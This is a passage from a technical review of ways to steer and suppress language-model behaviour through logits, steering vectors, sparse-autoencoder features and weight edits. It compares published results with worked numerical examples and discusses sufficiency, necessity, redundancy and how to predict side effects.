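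The advantage over prompting may be much smaller in practice, because An and colleagues used a base model, and models without instruction training follow prompts poorly. DExperts did no better than chance on reading level, which may reflect its setup more than a limit of guidance. The size of the bias also matters. Accuracy on reading level rose from 64.7% with a bias of 1.0 to 84.5% with 1.5, then fell at 2.0 and 2.5.

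### Logit biases and steering vectors on the same task

Chen and colleagues directly compared a logit penalty with activation steering, which An and colleagues did not test. The goal was to stop reasoning models from rechecking their work too often. To build the steering vector, Chen and colleagues took the average activation at line breaks before ordinary solution steps and subtracted the average at line breaks before passages where the model rechecked its work or changed approach. They then added the vector at every such line break. The penalty lowered the logits of words typical of rechecking or changing approach, usually by 3. The table gives accuracy and the average number of tokens per answer.

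| Model | Task | No intervention | Logit penalty | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Mathematics | 67.0%, 4,526 | 76.6%, 3,340 | 78.0%, 3,154 |
| | Programming | 18.5%, 8,205 | 25.8%, 7,050 | 28.5%, 6,923 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Mathematics | 85.8%, 3,389 | 87.4%, 2,807 | 89.4%, 2,661 |
| | Programming | 44.5%, 6,856 | 46.3%, 6,065 | 51.7%, 5,974 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Mathematics | 90.4%, 2,113 | 89.4%, 1,966 | 91.0%, 1,716 |
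| | Programming | 62.5%, 6,016 | 63.0%, 5,847 | 63.5%, 5,309 |

The steering vector did better than the penalty in every row, though often not by much. On mathematics in the smallest model, the vector gained 11 points and the penalty 9.6, a difference of seven problems out of 500. The vector's advantage was clearest on programming in the 7B model, where it gained 7.2 points and the penalty 1.8. Chen and colleagues had also used keywords to sort the passages for the vector, so the vector seems to have captured more than the words used to build it.

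Other steering vectors do little more than a logit bias would. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked Llama-3.2-1B whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model almost always answered "entailment", even for "Alice is married to Bob" followed by "Alice is married to Alice". Steering at layer 13 of 16 made the model label every contradiction correctly, and so did adding a bias of 3 to the logit for "contradiction". But Yuan and Vlachos applied both methods only to real contradictions, so a model that always answered "contradiction" would have scored perfectly.

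Further tests showed that the vector did roughly this. On statements that the model had judged correctly 99.6% of the time, steering cut accuracy to 40.4% by making the model report false contradictions. Steering only at the final label had the full effect, while steering only during the preceding reasoning had none. On three other reasoning benchmarks, the vector and the logit bias gave identical accuracy.

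In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in multiple-choice questions about social norms. They built a vector using one assignment of the letters A, B and C to the answers, then reassigned the letters. The vector shifted the scores more towards the original letter than towards the original meaning, mainly when they applied it at later layers. A part of the vector that strongly influenced the output made up 15.4% of its squared length but kept 96.3% of this effect.

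Any late-layer vector is worth comparing with a plain bias on the answer tokens, and multiple-choice tests are worth repeating with the letters reassigned. If the vector and the bias do equally well on new inputs, the bias is the simpler choice.

The same comparison makes sense when the aim is to shorten a model's reasoning. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes vectors that control how long a model reasons before it answers. Steering towards shorter reasoning raised the logit of the token that ends the reasoning far more than it changed the logits of random tokens. A bias on that one token might achieve much of the same result, but perhaps not all of it, since the vectors also affected words used within the reasoning.

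### Direct effects and what they miss

Logits can also help people choose among neurons, directions and SAE features. Adding αv to the residual stream changes the logit of token *t* directly by

Δzₜ = α(uₜ · v) / s

where uₜ is the token's unembedding vector and s is the scale of the final normalisation, treated as a constant. The vector v can be a neuron's write vector or an SAE feature's decoder direction. Suppose that α = 4 and s = 2, and that the dot products are 0.5 for "yes" and −0.3 for "no". The logits change by 1 and −0.6, which multiplies the odds of "yes" against "no" by e to the power 1.6, or about 5.

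The logit lens ranks the vocabulary by uₜ · v, which takes one matrix multiplication. It works best for late layers, because a vector at an early layer may have almost no direct effect on the logits and still control the output through later layers. For example, a direction could mark the subject of a sentence as plural without promoting any word, and a later layer could use that mark to raise the logit of "are".

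*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how much this can miss. Nadaf made vectors for 12 simple tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by subtracting the average activation on plain prompts from the average on prompts with worked examples. Some of the vectors made a model form past tenses or plurals, or translate into Spanish, with more than 90% accuracy. Yet the 50 tokens that a vector most promoted were mostly unrelated fragments. On average, only 0.3% to 3.5% of them, depending on the model, were correct answers to any question in the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector for naming capitals worked best around layer 6 or 7 of 32, so about 25 layers remained to turn a general instruction into a particular city.

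Nadaf also reports that steering produced the right capital in 88% of cases, while the capital was among the logit lens's top ten tokens in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer. This gap is harder to interpret because the lens was applied to the unsteered model and covered only the next token, while steering was scored as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens.

A candidate feature is worth testing if it has a strong direct effect on the intended words, but a weak direct effect is not a good reason to reject it, especially at an early layer. Arad and colleagues' output score is measured by running the model with the feature amplified, which partly avoids this problem.

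### Lenses, SAEs and probes in one framework

The logit lens can be used for steering as well as reading. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, described four methods as the same three steps, so that they could compare them. An encoder turns an activation x into a list of features z, someone changes one feature, and a decoder turns the list back into an activation:

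z = xD → change zᵢ to z′ᵢ → x̂′ = z′D⁻¹

| Method | What a feature stands for | How a change returns to the residual stream | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | One token | Approximate inverse of the unembedding matrix | Nothing beyond the model |
| Tuned lens (a logit lens with a learned correction) | One token | Approximate inverse of the corrected matrix | Training for the correction |
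| SAE | One learned dictionary entry | The SAE's decoder | A trained SAE and feature labels |
| Probe | One labelled concept | Adding the probe's weight vector | Labelled examples |

Bhalla and colleagues set the chosen lens or SAE feature to α times the largest feature value. Because the decoder is linear, this has the same effect as adding a multiple of one fixed direction to the reconstructed activation. The lens methods therefore steer the residual stream, and later layers still process the change, which they don't do with a logit bias.

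The researchers tested GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on 210 open-ended prompts. The targets were ten words or phrases, including "coffee", "yoga" and "San Francisco". They measured the intervention success rate, the share of 30-token outputs that contain the target. They also had a language model rate coherence, meaning grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. To compare intervention strengths, they divided the length of the change in the activation by the length of the original activation.

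The logit lens and tuned lens did best among the four methods, succeeding in about 50% and 60% of cases while keeping coherence within one point of its normal level. They damaged coherence more than the other methods at the same size of change, but needed much smaller changes. SAE features, probes and difference-in-means steering vectors all needed larger changes than the lenses, even though the probes classified every test example correctly. ReFT-r1, which was tested only on Gemma, was the main rival to the lenses for success at a given size of change. Prompting gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the internal methods.

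The test favoured the lenses because each target was a word and each lens feature is a token. Bhalla and colleagues also chose SAE features by their labels, and one labelled as referring to coffee sometimes promoted "beans" instead. Results were less consistent for broader targets. They could steer towards religious or gendered language with the logit lens by choosing ten relevant tokens for each, but could not use it to make the model write in French. Prompting was generally best for these targets too, especially for French.

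SAE edits were nearly perpendicular to lens edits for the same target, even when both succeeded. A direction can therefore make a model write "coffee" while having little direct effect on that word's logit. The results date from November 2024, with a revision in February 2025, and cover only models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they are better evidence about how the methods differ than about how well current models can be steered.

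### Tasks that suit logits

Logits are the natural choice when the task is about particular tokens. For example, software can force a choice between "yes" and "no" by banning all other tokens. But the resulting probabilities can mislead. If the model assigned 2% to "yes", 1% to "no" and the rest to answers like "It depends", the ban raises "yes" to 67%.

Banning tokens can also enforce a format. Liu found no single neuron that made a model write valid JSON, but software can work out which tokens the format allows at each step and ban all others. If the output isn't cut off, its syntax will be correct, although the content may still be wrong.

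A logit bias can have wider effects when the rest of the text depends on one token. If a model writes out "3 + 4 =" before solving it, banning "+" and raising "×" may be enough to make it multiply, because the model then solves the expression it has written. If it gives only the result, the bias would have to raise "12" for 3 and 4 but "10" for 2 and 5, so whoever sets it would need to know the answers already. For the same reason, a fixed bias cannot control most reasoning or achieve goals that require different actions in different situations.

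Acting on the logits gives partial control over style. Reading level and politeness depend partly on word choice, and An and colleagues controlled both through logits. But the warmth of a long hotel review also depends on which details it mentions and in what order, and favoring a list of warm words does not determine either. Even length is hard to control with a fixed bias on the logits. When Cohen and colleagues trained such a bias to shorten answers to mathematics problems, Llama's average answer fell from 941 tokens to 864, while fine-tuning with LoRA reduced it to 466.

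## Testing whether a behaviour can be suppressed

Amplifying a feature may make a model answer in French, but removing it may not stop the model from using French. A handle is sufficient for a behaviour if turning it up produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. Most of the experiments described so far tested sufficiency. Choosing a handle to stop a behaviour requires evidence of suppressibility instead, which is how much turning the handle down or removing it reduces the behaviour.

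### Sufficiency, necessity and redundancy

Suppose a model has two features, a and b, that both record whether the user wrote in French. Each equals 1 on French prompts and 0 on English ones. The model computes

m = 2a + 2b − 1

and answers in French if m is positive.

| Prompt | Intervention | a | b | m | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | None | 1 | 1 | 3 | French |
| English | None | 0 | 0 | −1 | English |
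| English | Raise a to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | French |
| French | Remove a | 0 | 1 | 1 | French |
| French | Remove both | 0 | 0 | −1 | English |
| French | Push a down to −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | English |

Feature a is sufficient for French answers but not necessary, because feature b carries the same information. This is called redundancy. Removing both features stops the French answers.

In the last row, pushing a below its normal range stops the model from answering in French, but only by cancelling the contribution from b. This may be good enough in practice, but it takes a larger dose and doesn't show that the model depends on a. A test of necessity should therefore ablate the handle, or clamp it to its usual value on prompts without the behaviour, rather than subtract a large fixed vector.

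A feature can also fail to induce a behaviour but still be a good candidate for suppressing it. If the model computed 2a + 2b − 3, it would need both features to answer in French. Raising a alone on an English prompt would not produce French, but removing a on a French prompt would stop the model from answering in French.

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) found what looks like redundancy in an image classifier. One SAE feature was active on tower-like shapes in pictures of both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered the classifier's accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected its accuracy on churches. Flovik suggests that churches have other recognisable features, such as steeples and stained glass, but did not test this by suppressing those as well. Since a feature can be necessary for some inputs and not for others, it is worth reporting suppression results separately for different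 kinds of prompt.

Flovik suppressed features by shrinking weights in the classifier's last layer. The method multiplies each weight by 1 − α|c|, or by zero if that is negative, where α is the dose and c is how strongly the feature writes to the coordinate that the weight reads. Suppose a class gets 4 units of its logit from a coordinate with c = 0.5 and 2 units from a coordinate that the feature doesn't touch. The logit falls from 6 to 4 at α = 1 and to 2 at α = 2, and stays at 2 at higher doses. If a behaviour levels off like this in a dose sweep, it makes more sense to look for the remaining source than to increase the dose.

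### How well single units separate concepts

A unit that responds to several concepts is hard to remove without affecting all of them. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAE features have this problem less than the coordinates of the hidden state, which the paper calls neurons. The tests used two models (Gemma-2-2B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1) and five sets of labelled text.

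They measured how differently a single unit behaves on different concepts, whereas the separability measures for steering vectors compare two classes of whole activations. For each of *k* concepts, they estimated the distribution f of the unit's activation, and then computed

JSD = H(M) − [H(f₁) + … + H(fₖ)] / k

score = √(JSD / log₂ k)

Here JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, M is the average of the *k* distributions, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The score is 0 if the unit behaves identically on all concepts and 1 if the distributions don't overlap.

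For example, a unit might have only two levels, high and low, and be high on 90% of sports articles and 10% of business articles. The average distribution is half high and half low, with an entropy of 1 bit, and the distribution for each topic has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The divergence is therefore 0.53 and the score is 0.73. If the unit is instead high on 60% of sports articles and 40% of business articles, the score is 0.17.

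Fereidouni and colleagues averaged the score over all the units in a layer. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B and two of its SAEs.

| Text and labels | Hidden-state coordinates | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (14 kinds of encyclopedia entry) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities (7 types) | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
| Emotions (6) | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
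| News topics (4) | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Parts of speech (4) | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |

SAE features separated the concepts better on every dataset, and the larger SAE did best. But the scores look high because the metric takes a square root. If all concepts are equally common, squaring a unit's score gives the share of the information about the concept that its activation provides, so a score of 0.680 corresponds to 46% and 0.405 to 16%.

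The comparison also favours SAEs in one respect, because any unit that is active for only one concept automatically scores 1, and SAE features are more likely to do so since they are rarely active. Even so, when Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech, about 18% of the features on the smaller SAE's lists appeared on all four, compared with 38% of the coordinates.

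### Full masking and partial suppression

The simplest way to suppress a concept is full masking, which sets the units most active on it to zero. This also removes whatever those units contribute to other concepts. Partial suppression instead reduces an activation according to how specific it is to the target concept.

Fereidouni and colleagues propose a partial method called attenuation via posterior probabilities, or APP. For an activation x, it estimates the probability that the text belongs to the target concept:

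π(x) = f_target(x) / [f₁(x) + … + fₖ(x)]

APP then multiplies the activation by 1 − π(x). If x is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the unit's average on the target concept, it leaves the activation unchanged, because the estimate would be unreliable there.

Suppose the target is sport, and a unit's activation averages 10 on sports articles, 6 on world news, and 4 on both business and science. All four distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 2. At an activation of 9, the curves for sport, world news, business and science have relative heights of 0.882, 0.325, 0.044 and 0.044. The probability of sport is 0.882/1.295 = 0.68, so APP reduces the activation to 9 × (1 − 0.68) = 2.9. The table compares this with full masking and with range masking, an earlier partial method that zeroes every activation in the target's normal range, here 5 to 15.

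| Activation | Probability of sport | After APP | After range masking | After full masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.68 | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Outside the range | 4 | 4 | 0 |

An activation of 6 is more likely to come from world news than from any other topic, and only APP preserves most of it.

Fereidouni and colleagues compared five suppression methods on hidden-state coordinates and on features from four SAEs. They measured selectivity as the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts, then repeated this with the model's confidence in the correct label. Four SAEs, five datasets and two measures gave 40 comparisons per method. APP was more selective on SAE features than on hidden-state coordinates in 38 of them, and full masking in only 19. AURA, an older method that scales down each unit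 by a fixed factor based on how well that unit detects the concept, was more selective on SAE features in all 40.

Partial suppression alone doesn't explain the advantage. By the same count, range masking was more selective on SAE features in only 22 comparisons, and adaptive dampening, also a partial method, in 29. Both use only a unit's activations on the target concept, while APP and AURA also take the other concepts into account. SAE features therefore seem to help most when the method distinguishes activations that are specific to the target.

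The next table shows how far each behaviour disappeared in Gemma-2-2B with one of the 65,000-feature SAEs. Each cell gives the loss of accuracy on the target concept, then the average loss on the other concepts, both in percentage points.

| Dataset | Coordinates, APP | Coordinates, full masking | SAE features, APP | SAE features, full masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 12.6, 1.3 | 36.4, 19.4 | 41.1, 1.2 | 41.3, 13.8 |
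| Named entities | 9.2, 1.2 | 25.9, 12.5 | 54.1, 3.3 | 55.3, 17.1 |
| Emotions | 6.6, 1.5 | 12.6, 8.7 | 26.8, 3.6 | 41.5, 29.5 |
| News topics | 35.6, 0.8 | 28.4, 18.7 | 62.4, 2.2 | 67.4, 7.1 |
| Parts of speech | 27.6, 5.1 | 71.0, 59.4 | 58.1, 27.8 | 67.6, 67.6 |

On coordinates, APP did little damage to other concepts partly because it suppressed the target weakly. On SAE features, it suppressed the target almost as much as full masking did on three of the five datasets, while damaging other concepts much less. Parts of speech were harder to suppress selectively. Full masking of SAE features reduced accuracy equally on the target and the other parts of speech, so it removed the model's ability to label parts of speech at all. Measuring accuracy only on the target would have made this look like a complete success.

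Accuracy can also understate damage. For news topics, fully masking SAE features lowered accuracy on the non-target topics by only 7.1 points, but the model's confidence in the correct label fell by 0.43 on both the target and non-target topics. The correct label often remained the most likely option even after losing much of its probability.

The experiment gives little evidence about redundancy across layers. Fereidouni and colleagues made every change just before the unembedding, and only at the token where the model gives its label. No later layer could restore the concept, so the test is close to banning the label's tokens. APP and AURA also adjust all the units in the layer that are active often enough, so the results don't show that any single unit is necessary. In the Llama model, APP was again more selective on SAE features than on coordinates in most cases, but it harmed general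 text prediction more. It raised perplexity by 1.3 to 7.1 on SAE features and by 0.03 to 0.27 on coordinates.

Higher separability went with more selective suppression. Across both models, the average separability score correlated at 0.77 with the selectivity of partial suppression and at 0.66 with that of full masking. Each data point is a whole layer or SAE on one dataset, so the correlation may help in choosing between dictionaries, but not in choosing which of their features to suppress.

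### Suppressing several features together

If a behaviour survives the removal of one feature, the next step is to suppress several related ones, because the SAE may have split one concept among them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen3-1.7B features together: philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers, and wonder about the cosmos. Their decoder directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities between −0.02 and 0.24.

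Suppressing the philosophy feature alone, at a dose of −1,000, reduced the share of introspective answers with philosophical vocabulary from 93% to 9%. However, the variety of words in Qwen's text also fell to 65% of normal. Suppressing the top feature in two other models reduced each model's own typical vocabulary, from 100% to 17% in Gemma-2-2B and from 97% to 40% in Llama 3.1 8B.

Subtracting all three Qwen features at a dose of 500 each unexpectedly damaged answers to unrelated tasks. Some recipes and tyre-changing instructions kept their normal layout but had invented codes such as "(CCL)" in place of ingredients or steps. Subtracting any one of the features alone at this dose did not cause this damage.

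As with amplification, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared interventions of about the same total size. They counted answers that contained at least two such codes or an invented numerical placeholder.

| What they subtracted | Answers with invented codes |
|---|---|
| The three related features | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| The philosophy feature alone, at twice the dose | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
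| Five sets of three unrelated features | 0 of 360 |

The random control shows that the size of the push is not the only cause. The researchers read the six flagged answers from random directions and found that most contained ordinary brackets or repeated phrases. The unrelated features also did a different kind of harm, making between 8% and 54% of answers repetitive or otherwise broken, compared with 4% for the three related features. The evidence against the single feature is weaker, because one case in 90 is statistically compatible with a rate not far below that for joint suppression.

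Suppressing only two of the three features had a smaller effect. Most recipes and tyre instructions stayed readable whichever pair the researchers suppressed, but explanations of a car engine became unreadable with every pair.

Results in other models were mixed. In Gemma, the clearest damage came from amplifying three related features rather than suppressing them. This made 58% of answers to unrelated tasks repetitive or broken, against 2% for random directions of the same size. In Llama, suppressing three features together broke 21% of these answers, suppressing one feature equally hard broke 12.5%, and random directions broke none. The difference between 21% and 12.5% could easily be due to chance, so Llama's results give no good reason to think that suppressing several features does more damage than suppressing one equally hard. The choice of direction still mattered in all three models.

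Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three Qwen features can replace one another but that the model needs at least some of them to write meaningful content. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it subtracted a fixed vector instead of removing whatever feature activity was present. The researchers had chosen features that were much more active in introspective answers than in recipes, so subtracting 500 in a recipe mostly pushes them far below their normal level, like setting a to −1 in the French example. Clamping all three to zero would better test whether recipes depend on them.

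### Predicting which behaviours can be suppressed

Knowing in advance which behaviours a given method can suppress would save work. The most detailed test of a way to predict this comes from robotics, and it involves editing weights rather than activations. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. For each skill, they trained a specialist model and subtracted the original weights from its weights to get a "task vector". They then subtracted this vector from the weights of a model that could perform many skills, and tested both the target skill and the others in simulation.

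They tried this on all ten skills in a set of tasks called LIBERO-Goal, which includes opening a drawer and pushing a plate. At a standard suppression strength, five of the skills mostly or completely disappeared when targeted, while the other skills kept 58% of their normal success rate on average. Three skills were not suppressed when targeted. For the remaining two, the target disappeared along with every other skill. Raising the strength by half suppressed the three remaining skills too, but left the robot unable to do anything.

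For one drawer-opening skill, Wang and colleagues also checked whether the edit had only broken the link between the skill and a particular instruction. With three reworded instructions, the original model succeeded on 80% to 95% of attempts, and the edited model failed every time. The same check is useful for language models.

The predictor is called the alignment score. It requires subtracting a small fraction of a task vector and measuring how far the model's final hidden state moves:

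alignment score = average movement on the target skill's inputs / average movement on other skills' inputs

The score is based on the idea that a skill should be easier to suppress if its own vector affects it more than it affects other skills. It is the movement on the target skill's inputs divided by the movement on the other skills' inputs, so movements of 1.2 and 1.0 give a score of 1.2. Calculating it requires some example inputs but no simulated runs of the edited robot.

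Among the ten LIBERO-Goal skills, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with suppressibility. It correctly ranked about 19 of the 21 pairs of one suppressible and one resistant skill. There was no reliable cut-off, because the resistant skills included one that scored 1.03 as well as the two lowest, at 0.86. The score predicts only whether the target skill disappears, so the two skills whose suppression also removed everything else count as suppressible.

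The ranking reversed in LIBERO-Spatial, a different set of tasks. Only one of the four skills tested there could be suppressed, and it had the lowest score. This would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so it is weak evidence that the relationship is generally reversed in such tasks, but it does show that a threshold from one set of tasks may fail on another. The similarity between task vectors was no better as a guide. Their average cosine was close to 0.01 in all four sets of tasks, although the damage to other skills varied greatly.

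Removing several skills at once worked badly. When Wang and colleagues subtracted two task vectors, scaled down to keep the total size similar, the remaining skills succeeded only 10% of the time. With three or more, nothing worked. A joint edit did remove one skill that had resisted suppression on its own, but it also removed the two skills it was supposed to keep.

Suppressing the behaviour also didn't remove the skill from the model. After 250 steps of retraining, the edited model opened the drawer in 85% of attempts, while a model that had never learned the skill failed every time after the same training.

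These results suggest that any predictor of suppressibility, including the separability score, needs to be checked on a few behaviours from the same family as the target. For example, someone who wants to suppress a formal style could first check whether the predictor correctly ranks other styles by how easily they can be suppressed. We can't tell from these results which language-model features can be suppressed.

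### Training a model to rely on a handle

When a behaviour has several redundant sources, it may be easier to train in a feature that suppresses the behaviour when turned off than to find an existing one. In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) reserved 16 of the 3,072 residual stream coordinates in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-Mini. They trained these coordinates to act as on/off flags for five concepts (dogs, cats, animals, food and programming), with one to four coordinates per concept.

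Training had two stages:

1. They inserted the correct flag values at every layer while the model learned from about 50,000 artificial texts. This gave the model a chance to use the flags before it had to produce them.
2. They stopped inserting the values and penalised the model for the squared difference between each flag and its correct value. The weight of this penalty rose gradually.

The labels recorded whether an answer required knowledge of a concept, even if the answer never named the concept. For example, an answer about the world's most popular pet would be labelled as about dogs. Training did not force the model to use the flags once it could set them correctly, and the model could store the same information in its 3,056 other coordinates.

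Ye and Cui tested whether the model used the flags by overwriting them at every layer. When they asked for a funny story with the flags for animals and dogs on, the model wrote about a dog. With animals on and dogs off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. When they asked for its favourite animal with animals off and food on, it answered about cooking.

Ye and Cui also looked for redundant copies of each concept by training probes to detect it. Before the flags existed, probes on all 3,072 coordinates had an average accuracy of 82.3%. Afterwards, probes limited to the 3,056 non-flag coordinates averaged 71.9%. Accuracy for finance, a concept without a flag, fell only from 87.0% to 85.4%, so the training itself probably doesn't explain most of the drop. Ye and Cui argue that a second copy of a concept takes up space the model could use for something else, so training gradually removes it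 once the flag is reliable.

This is a promising way to make a handle necessary, but there is still little evidence that it can suppress a behaviour. The steering results are individual examples without success rates. In each example where Ye and Cui forced one concept off, they also forced another on, which could have displaced the first. A direct test would turn off only the food flag on many requests for recipes and count how often the answer still involved food.

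The redundant copies hadn't disappeared either. Probes on the other coordinates still detected programming with 93.2% accuracy, down from 97.5%, and cats with 59.7%, down from 77.8%. The model may not use the information the probes detect, but programming would be the obvious concept to check for a remaining second route. Comparing this model with one trained on the same texts without flags would also show more clearly how much of the loss the flags caused.

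The method requires retraining all of the model's weights and knowing beforehand which concepts to control. Perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 11.04 to 11.16 with 16 reserved coordinates, but it rose to 12.04 with 64 and 12.22 with 128. Flags therefore seem better suited to a few important concepts than to a large dictionary.

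## Testing whether the effect is stable and contained

A feature that makes a model answer in French on ten test prompts may have a different effect on other prompts. It may also change the model's tone or its arithmetic. Benchmarks such as SteerScope test for side effects in written answers. Another approach, which uses less compute, is to record how steering with the feature changes the logits and the model's other features. This takes one extra run per context and no written answers, so it is practical for comparing hundreds of candidate features.

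### Measuring stability and collateral spread

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, defines a measure for each problem. Both were meant for SAE features, but they work for any handle that adds a vector to the residual stream. For each context *i*, one runs the model with and without the push and subtracts the logits. The result, Δᵢ, has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. If Δ̄ is the average of these changes over all contexts,

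stability = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)

A stability of 1 means the push changes the logits in the same direction in every context, though the size of the change may vary.

For collateral spread, one counts how many SAE features at a later layer change their activation by more than 0.05, and divides by the size of the effect:

collateral per effect = average number of features moved / average length of Δᵢ

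Without the division, a handle that did nothing at all would get the best score.

The table shows a push towards French in three contexts, for a vocabulary of only two tokens.

| Context | Change in logits of "oui" and "yes" | Length of change | Cosine with average change | Features moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 2 | (4, −3) | 5 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 3 | (−2, 0) | 2 | −1 | 8 |
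| Average of column | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.2 | 8 |

The stability is 0.2, and the collateral per effect is 8/4 = 2. In the third context, the push makes "oui" less likely. Duan also uses an absolute version of stability that ignores the sign of each cosine. Here it would be (0.8 + 0.8 + 1)/3 = 0.87, which makes the handle look reliable. The signed version is therefore more useful for controlling a behaviour.

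Signed stability also depends on the number of contexts, because each change is included in the average it is compared with. If *n* changes have equal length and are all perpendicular to each other, their signed stability is still 1/√*n*, which is 0.58 for three contexts and 0.06 for 256. A score from only a few contexts is therefore weak evidence of stability.

The collateral measure can't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. If a French feature in layer 12 activates a later feature for French grammar, that counts as collateral. The measure also depends on the dose, even though collateral is divided by the effect. When Duan raised the dose from 0.5 to 1 for one group of GPT-2 features, their collateral per effect rose from 0.76 to 1.71, probably because more changes crossed the fixed threshold. Two handles are therefore best compared at doses that produce effects of the same size.

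### Predicting side effects before steering

Duan tested whether statistics that take little compute can predict these side effects, using 300 SAE features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, Duan used 16 Wikipedia passages in which it was most active, 16 random ones, and 16 in which it was inactive or barely active. Duan added the feature's decoder direction once, at the last token, with a dose of 1.

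The predictors were of four kinds:

- Decoder geometry covers the lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors, the angle between them, and crowding. Crowding is the average absolute cosine between a feature's decoder direction and its nearest neighbours in the dictionary.
- Activation statistics describe how often and how strongly the feature is active.
- Co-activation statistics describe how many other features tend to be active at the same time.
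- The direct-logit footprint is how strongly and how broadly the decoder direction changes the logits through the unembedding alone.

Duan combined the predictors in a linear regression and tested it on held-out features. Without activation strength as a predictor, the regression's predictions had a rank correlation with signed stability of 0.55 in GPT-2, 0.59 in Pythia, 0.40 in Gemma and 0.45 in Llama. Their correlations with the number of features moved were 0.56, 0.61, 0.38 and 0.63, respectively. A feature's activation frequency alone predicted stability poorly, with correlations of at most 0.12.

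Predictions of collateral succeed partly because they predict how strong a feature's effect is. Llama's decoder vectors differ in length, and longer ones have a larger effect at the same dose. When Duan predicted collateral per unit of effect in Llama, the correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.47.

The more practical test was whether the predictions help people choose features. Duan trained the regression on some features, ranked the others by predicted stability and collateral, and took 25 to 32 features from each end of the ranking. The two groups had similar predicted effect sizes. The table shows the results of steering with each group on 256 or 512 new passages, with stability reported in its absolute version.

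| Model | Stability: predicted clean, predicted messy | Collateral per effect: predicted clean, predicted messy | Statistically clear benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610, 0.538 | 3.49, 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879, 0.803 | 0.68, 0.71 | Stability only |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220, 0.212 | 0.21, 0.28 | Collateral only |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174, 0.214 | 0.43, 0.45 | Collateral only, and small |

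Collateral per effect was 26% lower in the clean group in Llama, 13% lower in GPT-2 and 4% lower in Gemma. The GPT-2 figure is less certain than the Llama one because it was no longer statistically significant after the strictest correction for testing several hypotheses at once.

Comparing the best group with the worst also exaggerates the benefit, since nobody would deliberately choose the worst features. Duan also included random features. In GPT-2, the clean group was still more stable than the random one, but it no longer had a statistically clear advantage in collateral. In Gemma, the random features had practically the same collateral as the clean ones, so the ranking only helped to avoid bad features.

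Gemma's results also show why the sign matters. Signed stability was only 0.10 in the clean group and 0.08 in the messy group, barely above the 0.06 expected from 256 unrelated changes, so the same push must often have moved the logits in opposite directions.

All these pushes were very small. In Pythia, the average change in the model's predictions was about as large as moving a 50% chance to 56%, and in GPT-2 and Gemma it was smaller still. Steering that visibly changes a text needs a much larger push. When Duan doubled the dose in GPT-2, the clean features were still more stable but no longer had clearly less collateral. A feature that passes the screen should therefore be measured again at the dose the task needs.

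Screening also takes compute. Fitting the regression took steered runs on about 48 passages for each of up to 300 features, or roughly 14,000 runs, and it has to be refit for each new model or dictionary. Measuring stability and collateral directly for a shortlist of 20 features takes fewer than 1,000 runs. The regression is worth fitting when there are hundreds or thousands of features to rank, but direct measurement is simpler for a shortlist.

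### Why no single predictor works everywhere

In GPT-2, the best single predictor of the number of features moved was crowding, with a correlation of 0.47. In Pythia and Llama, it was the direct-logit footprint, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.46. In Gemma, the strongest correlation was between the length of the encoder vector and signed stability (0.35).

A simple approximation suggests why they differ. For a small push, the change in a later feature *j* is about

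Δuⱼ ≈ α(gⱼ · d)

where d is the decoder direction and gⱼ describes how feature *j* responds to small changes in the residual stream. With α = 1, a later feature with gⱼ · d = 0.08 counts as moved, and one with 0.03 does not. A push therefore has wide effects when d overlaps with many of the gⱼ vectors. The cheap statistics don't measure this overlap. They only tend to go along with it, and how closely they do so depends on the dictionary.

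A statistic also has to vary between features to predict anything. The decoder vectors in the GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma dictionaries all have the same length, so length can't distinguish their features, but in Llama's dictionary it varies by about a quarter. Average crowding is 0.39 in GPT-2's dictionary and 0.18 in Gemma's. Refitting the regression for each dictionary finds the statistics that work there, so the procedure carries over to new models better than any single predictor does.

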